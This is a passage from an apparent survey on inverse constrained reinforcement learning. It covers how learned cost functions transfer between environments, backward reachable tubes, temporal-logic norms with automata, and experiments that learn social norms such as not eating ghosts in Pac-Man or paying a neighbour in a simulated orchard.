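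This reverses the roles in the survey's example. The learner chose a cost just large enough to explain the expert's behavior, so a small change in the environment made that cost too small.

### Safe but useless

A robot that refuses to do anything the expert didn't do is safe in any environment and of little use in most. Yue and colleagues therefore also ask how much reward a learned cost function sacrifices after a move. Their Theorem 5.7 assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that the objective contains an entropy bonus. It also assumes that every policy spends at least some minimum share of its time in each permitted state. Up to constant factors, the loss is then no more than the larger of

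d² sin²θ and ε₁

Here d measures the error in the learned cost function. The angle θ measures how differently actions work in the two environments and is zero if they work the same way. The loss from a change in rewards alone is ε₁.

The formula explains why, in the earlier cases, an error in the learned cost may do no harm where the robot learned it but matter when the robot's actions lead to different places. However, the constants are so large that the theorem gives no practical guarantee. For a 7-by-7 grid with eight moves, a discount factor of 0.7, an entropy weight of 1, and rewards and penalties of at most 1 per step, the full bound multiplies ε₁ by more than a billion, while the most reward a robot could collect is about 3.3 points.

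A mistaken ban is also harder to override than a mistaken penalty. Suppose a delivery robot learns from an expert who habitually drives on the left, and it mistakes this habit for a rule. When roadworks close the left side, the robot will switch sides if it has learned a small penalty for driving on the right, but it will stop delivering if it has learned a ban.

### Is the dispute about learning or about use?

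Hugessen and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They write that IRL and ICRL learn the same cost function up to a scale factor, so a designer can treat the IRL cost as a constraint in the new environment and let the algorithm find a new multiplier. On this view, the penalty in the survey's example failed because the designer kept using it as a penalty.

Liu and colleagues doubt that this makes things easier. They argue that separating the cost function from its multiplier requires finding the multiplier that was optimal in the original environment, which still means solving the original constrained problem.

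The objection seems less serious than it first looks. The scale of the cost doesn't matter for a hard constraint, since any positive cost is a ban. For a soft constraint, the designer can measure the budget on the same scale as the cost. Suppose an expert crosses the garden on 10% of trips, and a learner using an entropy bonus of weight 1 explains this with a penalty of 3.2 per crossing. The expert's average penalty is then 0.32 per trip. A robot that must keep its own average at or below 0.32 will cross on at most 10% of trips on any street, whatever the original multiplier was. With only a fixed penalty of 3.2 per crossing, the robot could cross more often than that.

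How the correction was learned still matters in one respect, because more reward corrections than cost functions fit a given expert. A bonus of 2 for using the pavement explains the expert's trips as well as a penalty for crossing the garden does, but it can't be turned into a ban on gardens. A penalty of 5 on the underpass also fits, since the expert would avoid the underpass anyway. It does little harm as a penalty, but under a budget of zero it becomes a ban with no evidence to support it. The ICRL definition rules out both the bonus and the underpass penalty, because it allows extra cost only where the expert passed up a higher reward. Hugessen and colleagues discourage bonuses by favouring positive costs, but their method lets the cost grow freely in places the expert never visited.

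Most of the disagreement is therefore about how the learned cost function is used. Hugessen and colleagues show that IRL can find the constraint in the environment where the expert worked. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that the result is unreliable if a robot then uses it as a fixed penalty in a different environment. Separating the effects of learning and use would require learning a cost function by IRL and enforcing it as a constraint in a new environment. Neither paper reports this experiment.

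### The point of no return

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a learner usually forbids more states than the expert's constraint does, although both sides of this dispute assume it can recover the constraint itself. In their example, an expert drives a car through a forest without hitting any trees. The expert's constraint forbids the places where the trees stand, which they call the failure set, meaning the states in which the car has already failed. But a good driver also avoids states from which a crash is inevitable, such as heading for a trunk at high speed from a few metres away. A learner that looks for what the expert avoids will mark those states as forbidden too.

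Control engineers call the larger set the backward reachable tube. For a failure set F,

BRT(F) = the states from which, however the agent steers, some disturbance can force it into F

A disturbance is anything outside the agent's control, such as wind or a slippery surface. The tube always contains F, because an agent in F has already failed.

Lemma 4.1 proves that demonstrations can't distinguish F from the tube. An expert who must avoid F can never enter the tube, since entering it would inevitably lead to F. An expert who must avoid the whole tube can't enter F either, because F is part of the tube. Both experts therefore have the same policies available, and the same ones are best for both.

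Theorem 4.2 shows that an idealised learner recovers the tube exactly. The learner first trains a policy with an entropy bonus and no constraint, then trains a classifier to separate the states that policy visits from those the expert visits. The bonus spreads the learner's behaviour over all available options and the expert's over all safe ones. The states that only the learner visits are those from which failure is inevitable, and the ideal classifier gives them infinite cost.

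A real learner has limited data and an imperfect classifier, so it will only approximate this. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* adds that if the expert's choices differ from the assumed goal for reasons unrelated to safety, the learner will mark some safe states as forbidden, making the result too cautious.

### A rule learned from another body

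Unlike the failure set, the tube depends on how the expert's vehicle moves. Liu and colleagues say the constraint in their two-route example is independent of both the rewards and the way actions work. That is true for a robot that moves from cell to cell and can stop at will, but not for anything with momentum.

Suppose a narrow path leads straight to a flower bed, and the expert's vehicle brakes at 1 metre per second squared. At 2 metres per second, it needs 2 metres to stop, so the expert never gets closer than 2 metres to the flowers at that speed. The learner infers a ban on being within 2 metres of the flowers while approaching at 2 metres per second. The table shows how well the ban suits other robots at the same speed.

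| Robot | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance | Effect of the learned ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimble | 4 | 0.5 m | Makes it slow down 1.5 m too early |
| Same as the expert's | 1 | 2 m | Exact |
| Heavily loaded | 0.5 | 4 m | Takes effect 2 m too late |

The nimble robot loses a little time. The loaded robot will reach the edge of the forbidden region too fast to stop if it only checks whether its next position is allowed. If it plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes, it will start braking 4 metres away, because the learned ban also covers the flower bed and the robot can work out how to avoid it. A learned constraint is therefore safe to transfer to a clumsier machine only if that machine does this kind of planning.

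For a machine that moves like the expert's, the tube is more useful than the failure set, because the machine doesn't have to discover which approaches already make failure unavoidable. The paper on control barrier functions builds on this by using the learned constraint to train a safety filter, a program that watches another controller's commands and changes them as little as possible to keep the machine in the safe region. The filter relies on the machine always being able to stay safe within that region, which may not be true of a machine with a different body.

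The same dependence limits what people can learn from inspecting a learned rule. The town's norm is "don't drive on the flowers", but a company that inspects the learned constraint will find a margin around each flower bed that widens with speed. Companies with different vehicles would extract different margins from the same norm. If a company pooled its records from both vehicles without noting which was which, the learned constraint would allow the loaded vehicle into places where only the nimble one can still avoid the flowers.

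Labelled records from several vehicles could help instead. Each vehicle's tube contains the flower bed, so the region shared by all the tubes is a better guess at the norm itself than any single tube. The guess gets closer as the vehicles get more nimble, because a vehicle that could stop instantly would drive right up to the flowers.

### Allowing for a world that differs

A gap between the simulator and the real street causes a related problem even when the robot's body stays the same. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification*, show that this gap can make the inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. To prepare for it, they add an opponent to the simulation, a second policy whose interference represents ways the real environment might differ. The robot learns to act safely despite the opponent, and the algorithm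 then adjusts the constraint until the robot's behaviour matches the expert's demonstrations.

In the braking example, this would mean training a robot that normally brakes at 1 metre per second squared against an opponent that can weaken its brakes to 0.5. The robot would learn to start braking 4 metres from the flowers and would be safe as long as its braking stayed between those two values. On a dry street it would be slower than necessary, and on ice, where it might brake at only 0.2, it would still slide into the flower bed. Xu and Liu report that their method works in both grid-like and continuous environments. Yue and colleagues comment that it covers only a predefined and limited range of variation, which leaves transfer to new environments largely unexplored.

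Even a perfectly learned constraint doesn't guarantee safe behaviour if the robot trains in an inaccurate simulator. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that a policy can satisfy its constraints in training and easily violate them in a real environment that works differently. Suppose the robot never slips on the path beside the hedge in the simulator, but on the real path it slips into the garden once in a thousand trips. A robot with an absolute ban on gardens will still use that path, because the path was safe in training.

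## Can norms about order, permission and past events be learned?

Many everyday norms depend on what happened earlier. For example, a delivery robot may cross a garden only if the householder has already agreed. The robot's step through the gate has the same position and action either way, so a cost function c(s, a) gives it the same value. The function therefore either penalises the robot for crossing with permission or fails to penalise it for trespassing.

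Suppose the robot can call the owner on an intercom at the street corner, and the owner agrees on half of all trips. The human expert crosses the garden whenever the owner agrees and otherwise takes the pavement. If the records contain only positions and movements, the expert appears to cross on half of the trips for no reason. The table shows what several of the earlier methods would learn from these records.

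| Learner | What it infers | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|
| List of bans, as in Scobee and Sastry | No ban, because demonstrations cross the garden | Always crosses |
| Scores, as in Anwar and colleagues | A score of 0.37 for the garden | Hardly ever crosses, even with permission |
| Quota, as in Gaurav and colleagues | One crossing per two trips | Crosses half the time, whatever the owner said |

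The robot with the quota crosses as often as the expert, but it trespasses on a quarter of all trips. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because they don't include the owner's answer.

### A memory for permission

The usual fix is a small automaton, a machine that moves between a few memory states when certain events occur. Three states are enough for the garden.

| Memory state | If the owner agrees | If the robot enters the garden |
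|---|---|---|
| No permission | Change to "permission" | Change to "violation" |
| Permission | No change | No change |
| Violation | No change | No change |

The designer joins the memory state q to the robot's ordinary state s, so that the robot chooses its actions from both. The chance of each move stays the same, and the memory follows from the events:

P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

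Here L(s′) lists the named events that occur on arrival in s′, and δ is the automaton's rule for changing memory states. The result is another MDP, so a cost function can penalise entering the garden without permission and assign no cost to permitted crossings. A town with 100 positions becomes an MDP with 300 states, far fewer than a full record of past moves would need.

The earlier methods work on these joined states. In ten trips, the expert hears "no" five times and takes the pavement each time. For a maximum-entropy expert with β = 1, those five trips are about 700 times as likely under a ban on crossing without permission as under no rule. The other five trips show that crossing with permission is allowed.

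The memory also gives the robot a reason to ask. Suppose each call deducts 0.2 points. A robot that calls earns 10 on half its trips and 9 on the rest, which averages 9.3 after the deduction. Going straight to the pavement earns 9. If the owner agreed on fewer than one trip in five, the robot would stop calling and always take the pavement. It would still respect the ban, so a norm that it must always ask is a separate obligation.

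Small changes to a norm change the automaton. If the owner can withdraw permission, withdrawing it must reset the memory to "no permission". If each permission covers one crossing, leaving the garden must also reset the memory. When the expert's version of the norm is unknown, the learner has to search among automata, or among formulas that software can translate into automata.

### A language for rules about time

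Temporal logic provides such formulas by adding words for time to "and", "or" and "not". Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, includes "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Versions for describing the past use "historically" (at every step so far), "once" (at some step so far) and "since".

In this language, the garden norm is "historically, if the robot is in the garden, then once the owner agreed". A version that covers withdrawal requires that, whenever the robot is in the garden, the owner has not withdrawn permission since last agreeing. The LTL formula for "stay out of the garden until the owner agrees" is stricter, because "until" requires the awaited event to happen. If the owner refuses and the robot takes the pavement, the trip violates that formula. The operator "release" expresses the same rule without requiring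 the owner ever to agree.

### Rules that random behaviour would break

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) tests this kind of inference on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot starts with the rule that it must reach a recharging tile without touching lava. Five demonstrations show an additional rule that a robot that has stepped in water must dry off on a brown tile before recharging, so whether it may recharge depends on where it has been.

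The candidates are 930 formulas, which a small grammar builds from the four tile colours and combines with the known task. The score compares the demonstrations with random behaviour. Write p for the share of demonstrations that satisfy a formula and r for the chance that a robot acting at random would satisfy it. With N demonstrations, the formula's probability is roughly proportional to

exp( N [ p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ] )

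or zero if p is below r. When every demonstration complies, this becomes (1/r)ᴺ. The likelihood of a ban has the same form, but there the comparison is with an expert who seeks reward.

If a robot acting at random would follow the garden norm on 60% of trips, ten compliant demonstrations favour the norm over "anything goes" by about 165 to 1. If one of the ten breaks the norm, the ratio is still about 10 to 1, whereas a single violation would eliminate the norm from Scobee and Sastry's search.

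The search starts with the strictest formulas and works towards looser ones. It skips any formula that accepts no more demonstrations than a stricter one directly before it. It computed r for 172 of the 930 candidates in about 95 seconds and returned exactly the intended rule about drying off. This shows that the search can recover a history-dependent norm when the candidates include it, though the test used one small grid and demonstrations chosen to convey the rule.

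The comparison with random behaviour also makes the method favour strict rules. If two formulas accept the same demonstrations and one is stricter, the method chooses the stricter one whenever a robot acting at random would sometimes break the extra requirement, whether or not the expert ever had a reason to break it. The method avoids choosing "do exactly what the expert did" only because its list of candidate formulas is limited.

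*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts the approach to maximum causal entropy and reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2021) extends the search to automata themselves, but with a small number of events that the designer defines in advance.

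### Trying, succeeding and results

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, search a wider space of LTL formulas, which can be any length but must begin with "always". Their genetic algorithm swaps and alters parts of the formulas in a population and keeps the best. It scores each formula on length and violation cost. The violation cost of a trip is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete for the formula to hold, with later steps counting less. A good formula has a much lower violation cost for the demonstrations than for random behaviour.

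In the first test, an agent follows the rule "always be in the good state", but its only useful action succeeds 1% of the time. Three demonstrations of ten steps each contain one success. When the algorithm considered only the states the agent reached, the right formula was among the best in 2 of 20 runs, and most runs returned a rule that nothing could satisfy. When it considered the agent's actions, the right formula was among the best in all 20. Actions also matter for learning norms about asking, because an expert who rings the bell and gets no answer has still asked, and a learner can't tell unless the records include the ring.

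The second test used a cleaning robot with the rule "always keep vacuuming until the room is clean". None of the 20 runs recovered this rule, and all returned two simpler formulas, "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean". Kasenberg and Scheutz say these arguably describe the behaviour better, because they are shorter and produce the same trips. That is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, but the learned formulas describe only the result and leave out what the original rule told the robot to do. A learner that favours short formulas can miss a process norm whenever a rule about outcomes fits the records equally well.

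Each run in the cleaning world took about nine hours when the algorithm considered actions, although this world has only 77 states and five actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz also acknowledge that ordinary IRL could easily recover a suitable reward in both tests and would probably be faster.

### Rules in place of lists

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, focus more on making learned norms readable and transferable. Their candidate norms are logic programs, sets of if-then rules such as "if a position is off the road, don't drive there". Unlike a list of forbidden squares, such a rule also applies on a new map.

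The method alternates between inferring a ban from the demonstrations and searching for rules that allow the demonstrated behaviour but forbid everything banned so far. Baert and colleagues report that it produced compact programs for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and for a traffic simulator. A reinforcement learning agent that received a program in advance trained faster and didn't violate the norms during training or afterwards.

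However, these rules summarise bans on an action in a particular state and add no memory of earlier events. A rule can therefore depend on the owner's permission only if the state already records the owner's answer.

### Learning the rule and the behaviour together

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) combines the search for temporal formulas with the game that Kim and colleagues used for ordinary constraints. A genetic algorithm looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the robot's earlier trips break as often as possible, and it penalizes long formulas. The robot then learns to earn as much reward as it can under that formula, using states joined to an automaton, and the two steps repeat. The formulas compare individual measurements with thresholds that the algorithm also learns, such as a distance of less than 0.08 from a green region.

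The table shows one learned formula for each of four simulated tasks. The last column counts only trips that satisfy the learned formula, so it measures errors in the formula separately from the robot's failures to follow it.

| Task | Hidden rule | Trips that break the hidden rule |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
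| Wiping | Press on the surface only between two points | 0% |
| Peg insertion | Keep the required contacts while tilting and inserting the peg | 11.2% |

The first rule is close to a permission norm, with the green region standing for the owner's agreement. The learned version had nearly the right distances for all three colours. The rule of visiting three places in order was harder to learn.

The trained policies also had trouble following the rules, breaking the true rule on 63.3% of trips in new peg-insertion settings. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the measure, which counts a trip as a violation even if only one time step is wrong, and to their Lagrangian training, which softens the constraint in favour of reward. The much lower figure in the table suggests that errors in the learned rule explain only part of the problem.

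The memoryless methods of Anwar et al., Jang et al. and Kim et al. did far worse, breaking the rules on more than 85.9% of trips in the new settings. This is strong evidence that such tasks require memory, but none of these methods received an automaton, so the test doesn't show whether these older methods would do as well with the right memory added to their state.

### Obligations and making amends

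An automaton can also represent obligations. Suppose the robot must close the garden gate after crossing. Passing through the gate sets the automaton's memory to "gate open", closing the gate resets it, and ending the trip with the gate open is a violation. The obligation needs a deadline, here the end of the trip, because a robot that only has to close the gate "eventually" can delay forever without violating it.

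An expert's action suggests an obligation when the nominal reward discourages it. If closing the gate lowers the reward by 0.1, a maximum-entropy expert with β = 1 and no duty to close it would do so on about 48% of trips. Ten closings in a row therefore favour an explanation beyond the reward by about 1,700 to 1, but that explanation could be a habit rather than a duty.

Some duties, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only after someone has broken another duty. For example, a robot that has trespassed should tell the owner. Many ICRL methods require demonstrations without violations, so the demonstrations never show what the expert does after a trespass. In the closest experiment, by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a robot that got wet had to dry off before recharging, but it was allowed to get wet.

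Even with suitable records, the scoring can fail. Suppose a formula says "never trespass, and after any trespass tell the owner". Once the robot trespasses, the formula is false whatever happens next, so a yes-or-no score gives no credit for telling the owner. Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost gives no credit either. Deleting the moment of trespass from the trip removes both the trespass and the reason to report it, so trips with and without a report have the same cost. The designer can avoid this by treating the two duties as separate constraints, each with its own cost.

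### When norms conflict

Suppose the robot must deliver urgent medicine within ten minutes, the pavement route is too slow and the owner doesn't answer. If both norms are hard constraints, no policy satisfies them. A human expert might cross the garden anyway, and many learners would infer the wrong norms from that trip. In the method of Cho and colleagues, one crossing without permission reduces the score of the correct garden rule to zero.

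*Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) gives learned constraints weights to handle norms that may conflict. If a trespass has a weight of 5 and late medicine a weight of 8, the robot crosses one garden to arrive on time but won't cross two, because two trespasses would total 10. A rule with an exception, such as "stay out without permission unless the medicine is urgent", allows both crossings. Records of emergencies that involve only one garden fit both the weighted constraints and the rule with an exception.

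Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, study an agent whose norms have already been written in a deontic logic. The agent learns how to act under the norms, but it doesn't learn the norms. They describe a care robot that reminds someone to take medication, helps with a shower and prepares breakfast. The quickest order of these tasks may conflict with the expectations that breakfast usually follows the shower and that medication follows breakfast, except on fasting days.

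The designer supplies a reward for the task and a formula with a required probability, such as "with probability at least 0.85, avoid the hazard until reaching the goal". The algorithm starts with a policy that meets this requirement, then considers one state at a time and switches to a more rewarding action only if the probability stays high enough. Makarova and Abbas prove that it stops at a policy that no single permitted switch can improve, which may not be the best policy overall. In a test with six states, it stopped at such a policy and missed the best one. Adding random switches helped, but with the hazard formula even the most successful setting found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas don't yet address conflicts between norms.

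### Unnamed events and rare sequences

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. In the peg task of Cho and colleagues, each state consists of 22 numbers, which gives 4,004 basic formulas with one or two comparisons each, before any are combined. The algorithm therefore starts with only a subset of them.

Someone also has to choose which events a formula can mention. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues supplied four tile colours, and Cho and colleagues gave every method the measurements that the hidden rules used. Suppose the delivery records include when the gate opens but not what the owner says. If the owner usually opens the gate after agreeing, a learner may infer "enter only after the gate has opened", and the robot will then trespass when the wind blows the gate open. A designer who decides to record the owner's answer has already guessed that permission matters,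 which is much of the norm.

Rare sequences are also hard to learn. If the owner agrees and then withdraws permission on 1% of trips, the company needs 299 recorded trips for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. An expert who ignored withdrawals would still take the pavement 27% of the time, so seeing the expert take it once after a withdrawal favours the withdrawal rule by only 3.7 to 1. Three such observations favour it by about 51 to 1, but collecting them takes 300 trips on average.

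Until then, the answer depends on how the method scores formulas. The method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues would select the stricter rule, in which withdrawal counts. The method of Kasenberg and Scheutz could return both versions, one shorter and the other better at separating the expert's behaviour from random behaviour, and the designer would choose between them.

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest letting the learner choose new situations for the expert to demonstrate. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) addresses active learning for temporal rules. In the garden example, the company could ask the expert to demonstrate a delivery where the owner agrees and then changes their mind. A few staged trips like this could replace the 300 ordinary ones.

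## Have these methods learned social or ethical norms?

In most experiments so far, the hidden rules concerned walls, speed limits and coloured tiles. A smaller group of studies tried to learn norms of conduct, such as sparing an opponent or paying a neighbour for work. In most of these studies, the demonstrators were programs that the researchers had designed to follow the norm.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

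In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018; journal version 2019), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues taught a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The player earns 10 points for each of 97 dots and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. Two capsules in the maze make the ghosts harmless for 40 frames. Eating a ghost during that time earns 200 points, so a player who avoids doing so gives evidence of the norm.

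The system learns two policies and switches between them:

1. IRL infers a reward function from 100 demonstrations of play without ghost-eating. Reinforcement learning on that reward then produces a constraint policy.
2. Reinforcement learning on the game's own points produces a reward policy.
3. A contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option pays best in which circumstances, picks one of the two policies at every step.

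Over 100 games, the reward policy averaged 1,676 points out of a maximum of about 2,170. The constraint policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The maximum score without eating ghosts was about 1,370, so the constraint policy followed the norm and still played well.

The bandit learns from a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the game's points, with weights λ and 1 − λ, where the user chooses λ. The player ate many ghosts when λ was below 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate values of λ, the bandit learned to use the constraint policy whenever a ghost was edible and the reward policy otherwise. Noothigattu and colleagues kept the two policies separate mainly because this lets anyone watching see which one is in use.

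A penalty would produce this sharp switch. After rescaling, the inferred reward subtracts about 930 points for each ghost eaten. If only immediate rewards count, this penalty cancels the game's 200-point reward when 930λ = 200(1 − λ), which gives a λ of about 0.18, not far from the observed value. By the same rough calculation, a player trained with λ = 0.4 would start eating ghosts if the game awarded more than 620 points for each.

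A program, not a person, played all the demonstration games. It lost 1,000 extra points for eating a ghost and made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. Noothigattu and colleagues say they would have preferred human demonstrations. They also gave the learner only four features to weigh, including the number of ghosts eaten, so it didn't have to learn that ghosts mattered.

The learner recovered the norm against eating ghosts but overestimated its strength. For the demonstrator, eating a ghost was as bad as losing 80 dots, after allowing for the 200-point bonus, but in the inferred reward it was as bad as losing about 340 dots.

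### Is the result a moral policy?

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that nothing in this system justifies calling the behaviour moral. They start from the philosophical view that morality and self-interest are separate domains with their own standards, so an act can meet one standard and fail the other. On this view, an agent's policies can be morally better or worse only if it has a distinct moral reward function. The reward that IRL inferred for Pac-Man mixes the two domains, because it combines points for dots and for winning with the penalty for ghosts.

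The criticism is fair and favours ICRL over plain IRL. An ICRL learner would start with the game's points and look only for what they leave out, here the extra 1,000-point loss for each ghost. But separating this penalty from the points doesn't make it a moral one. If ghosts were poisonous, a player who cared only about its own health would avoid them too, and the learner would infer the same constraint.

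A designer can get the same behaviour without demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a Pac-Man agent that stopped eating ghosts after its designers wrote a norm of "benevolence" in a deontic logic. Learning from 100 games has little practical advantage for a norm that takes one sentence to state, so the Pac-Man experiment with demonstrations is mainly a test of the method.

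### Norms that people sometimes override

Glazier and colleagues treat norms of this kind as penalties, which their 2021 method, MESC-IRL, learns from demonstrations. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) tests the method further. The learner gives a penalty to each of 92 grid features, made up of 81 cells, eight moves and three colour labels. It starts from the known reward and compares the trips it predicts with the demonstrated ones. If the predicted trips touch blue cells more often, the learner raises the penalty for blue.

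The method then turns each penalty into a probability that the feature is constrained:

ζ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ))

Here σ measures how widely rewards vary, combining the original grid and the learned one. A penalty equal to σ gives a probability of 50%, and a penalty of 3σ gives 88%. This score is useful for comparing grids with different rewards, but "probability" is a misleading name for it. A feature with no penalty scores 27%, and the same penalty gets the same score regardless of how many demonstrations it was learned from.

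Glazier and colleagues tested the method with hard constraints on the grid that Scobee and Sastry used, treating any feature with a score of at least 0.6 as forbidden. It produced fewer false constraints than Scobee and Sastry's method when there were few demonstrations, and did about as well when there were more. Raising the cut-off above 0.7 reduced false constraints further, but the learner then missed real constraints, which made its predicted trips less like the demonstrations.

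The tests of soft constraints used random grids in which each violation carried a 50-point penalty. As the number of demonstrations rose towards 100, the method inferred fewer constraints that didn't exist, and its trips matched the demonstrations more closely. The 2021 paper also reports that it missed fewer real constraints. The 2022 paper drops that measure, on the grounds that demonstrations can't reveal a forbidden cell in a corner nobody would visit. It is reasonable not to fault the method for missing such a cell, but a user still needs to know how many norms it missed.

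### A model of human deliberation

An agent that has learned a penalty for violating a norm still needs a way to weigh the norm against its goal. Glazier and colleagues use a psychological model called multi-alternative decision field theory for this. In each round, the agent considers either the goal or the constraints, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. It compares each action with the others on that criterion and adds the result to that action's running score. Similar actions reduce each other's scores. After some rounds, the agent takes the action with the highest score.

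People often prefer a compromise between speed and a norm, which the deliberation model can reproduce but simple averaging can't. Suppose a courier can cross the garden, clip its edge or stay on the pavement. The courier would choose these with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 if only speed mattered, and 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 if only the norm mattered. Any weighted average of the two gives clipping the edge a probability of 1/3. The other two options share the remaining 2/3, so at least one of them is at least as likely as the compromise.

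In 100 random grids, the deliberating agent took shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than the weighted-average agent at the same weights. Some of that advantage may come from its choices being less random. The weighted-average agent draws each action at random from the combined probabilities, whereas the deliberating agent accumulates evidence and takes the best-scoring action.

These results also give little evidence about whether the trade-offs are human-like. The demonstrators were programs that followed the best policy for the constrained grid, and the researchers varied the weights instead of estimating them from anyone's choices. The claim about people is based on earlier psychology experiments, and Glazier and colleagues list tests with human decision makers as future work.

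The 2022 paper also tests transfer. The learner received 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved to another with different colours, constraints, start and goal. Across 50 such pairs of grids, a learner that kept its old penalties earned more reward and matched the demonstrations better than one that started without them. But both learners also received 50 new demonstrations on the second grid. The experiment therefore shows that old penalties are a helpful starting point, but not whether a robot could follow a learned norm where nobody had demonstrated it.

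### Watching a whole community

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates how a newcomer learns a community's customs from many people at once, using agents that share an orchard and a river. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and each agent has its own territory and a role. The norms include a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory, a duty for cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted, and a duty for farmers to pay their cleaner in apples.

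The newcomer assumes that everyone mostly follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. As in ICRL, when an agent passes up a gain, the newcomer treats this as evidence that the action needed to get it is prohibited. Because it assumes the norms are shared, it can combine its observations of different agents.

In the main experiment, the newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms, five of which were in force. The table shows how many of the five the newcomer found and how many of the norms it inferred were actually in force.

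| Steps watched | Share of real norms found | Share of inferred norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

This is fast compared with earlier methods that learned norms by trial and error, which needed millions of steps. But the final averages imply about nine false norms alongside the four real ones. More demonstrations reduced the number of false bans in Scobee and Sastry's grid, whereas here the share of inferred norms that were false grew with more observation.

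Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan trace the false norms to two causes. The first is what they call accidentally fulfilled prohibitions. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so no one moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer inferred a ban on doing so. The second is that the method updates its belief in each norm separately, so it can't use one norm to explain away another. A duty to clean at 30% pollution makes a duty at 40% look plausible too.

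The newcomer made the opposite mistake with the farmer's duty to pay. Farmers had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to hand over the apples and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer still gave this norm a probability of only 0.4, because it treated the failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist.

Duties also disappeared when experienced agents "died" and novices replaced them. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the community forgot its duties even with lifespans of 600 steps. A novice could learn a ban from all five other agents but a cleaner's duties only from the other cleaner. Agents that were unsure of the norms kept changing which norms they followed, and often dropped a duty half-finished.

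In a final experiment, three agents started without any norms and watched one another. They converged on a shared set, but many of the norms served no purpose. Any system that infers norms from other machines could pick up useless norms in the same way, because agreement among machines doesn't show that a norm came from people or benefits anyone.

The community again consisted of programs, and the researchers had built its norms into the agents and also put them on the list of candidate norms. These norms are still much richer than the bans on places in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, which couldn't express a duty that applies only to cleaners.

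### Norms from real people

Human demonstrators are less common than artificial ones. Scobee and Sastry's volunteers walked around a physical obstacle, and the human drivers in the highway benchmark were only the traffic around an artificial expert. Chou and colleagues taught a robot bartender from human demonstrations, but they had specified in advance that the customer had a box-shaped personal zone.

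In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to inferring norms that nobody wrote down beforehand. They recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people playing a simple computer game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and each wants to cross a junction first. Players lose points for changing speed and earn 50 for crossing first. In a collision, the driver loses 100 points and the pedestrian loses 150.

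The researchers sorted the encounters by the players' combined score and compared good ones with bad ones. They found three principles in the good encounters: it became clear early who would go first, one player gave way while the other took priority, and the player with the better position and speed usually went ahead. They then wrote these principles into the instructions for five language models and tested the models on moments replayed from the human games. With the instructions, three of the models had a lower estimated risk of collision than people and still crossed first about as often.

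In live games with people, a smaller model trained on the same principles scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of humans. This is good evidence that the principles help a machine coordinate with unfamiliar people. But the researchers worked out the principles themselves, so the study doesn't show that a constraint learner could have found them. The test also used the same game as the recordings.

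The scoring rules may also have produced some of what Yang and colleagues call norms. Cars tended to go first even when neither player had a head start, which makes sense in a game that penalizes the pedestrian more for a collision. On a real street, many people would expect the driver to give way because the pedestrian is more vulnerable.

Robots that move among people can also learn good conduct as a reward, and research on them faces a similar question about what the data show. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both the movements of nearby people and the layout of the scene to learn such a reward. A robot trained this way may keep a polite distance from people, but the reward doesn't show whether it would still do so if it could gain enough by moving closer.

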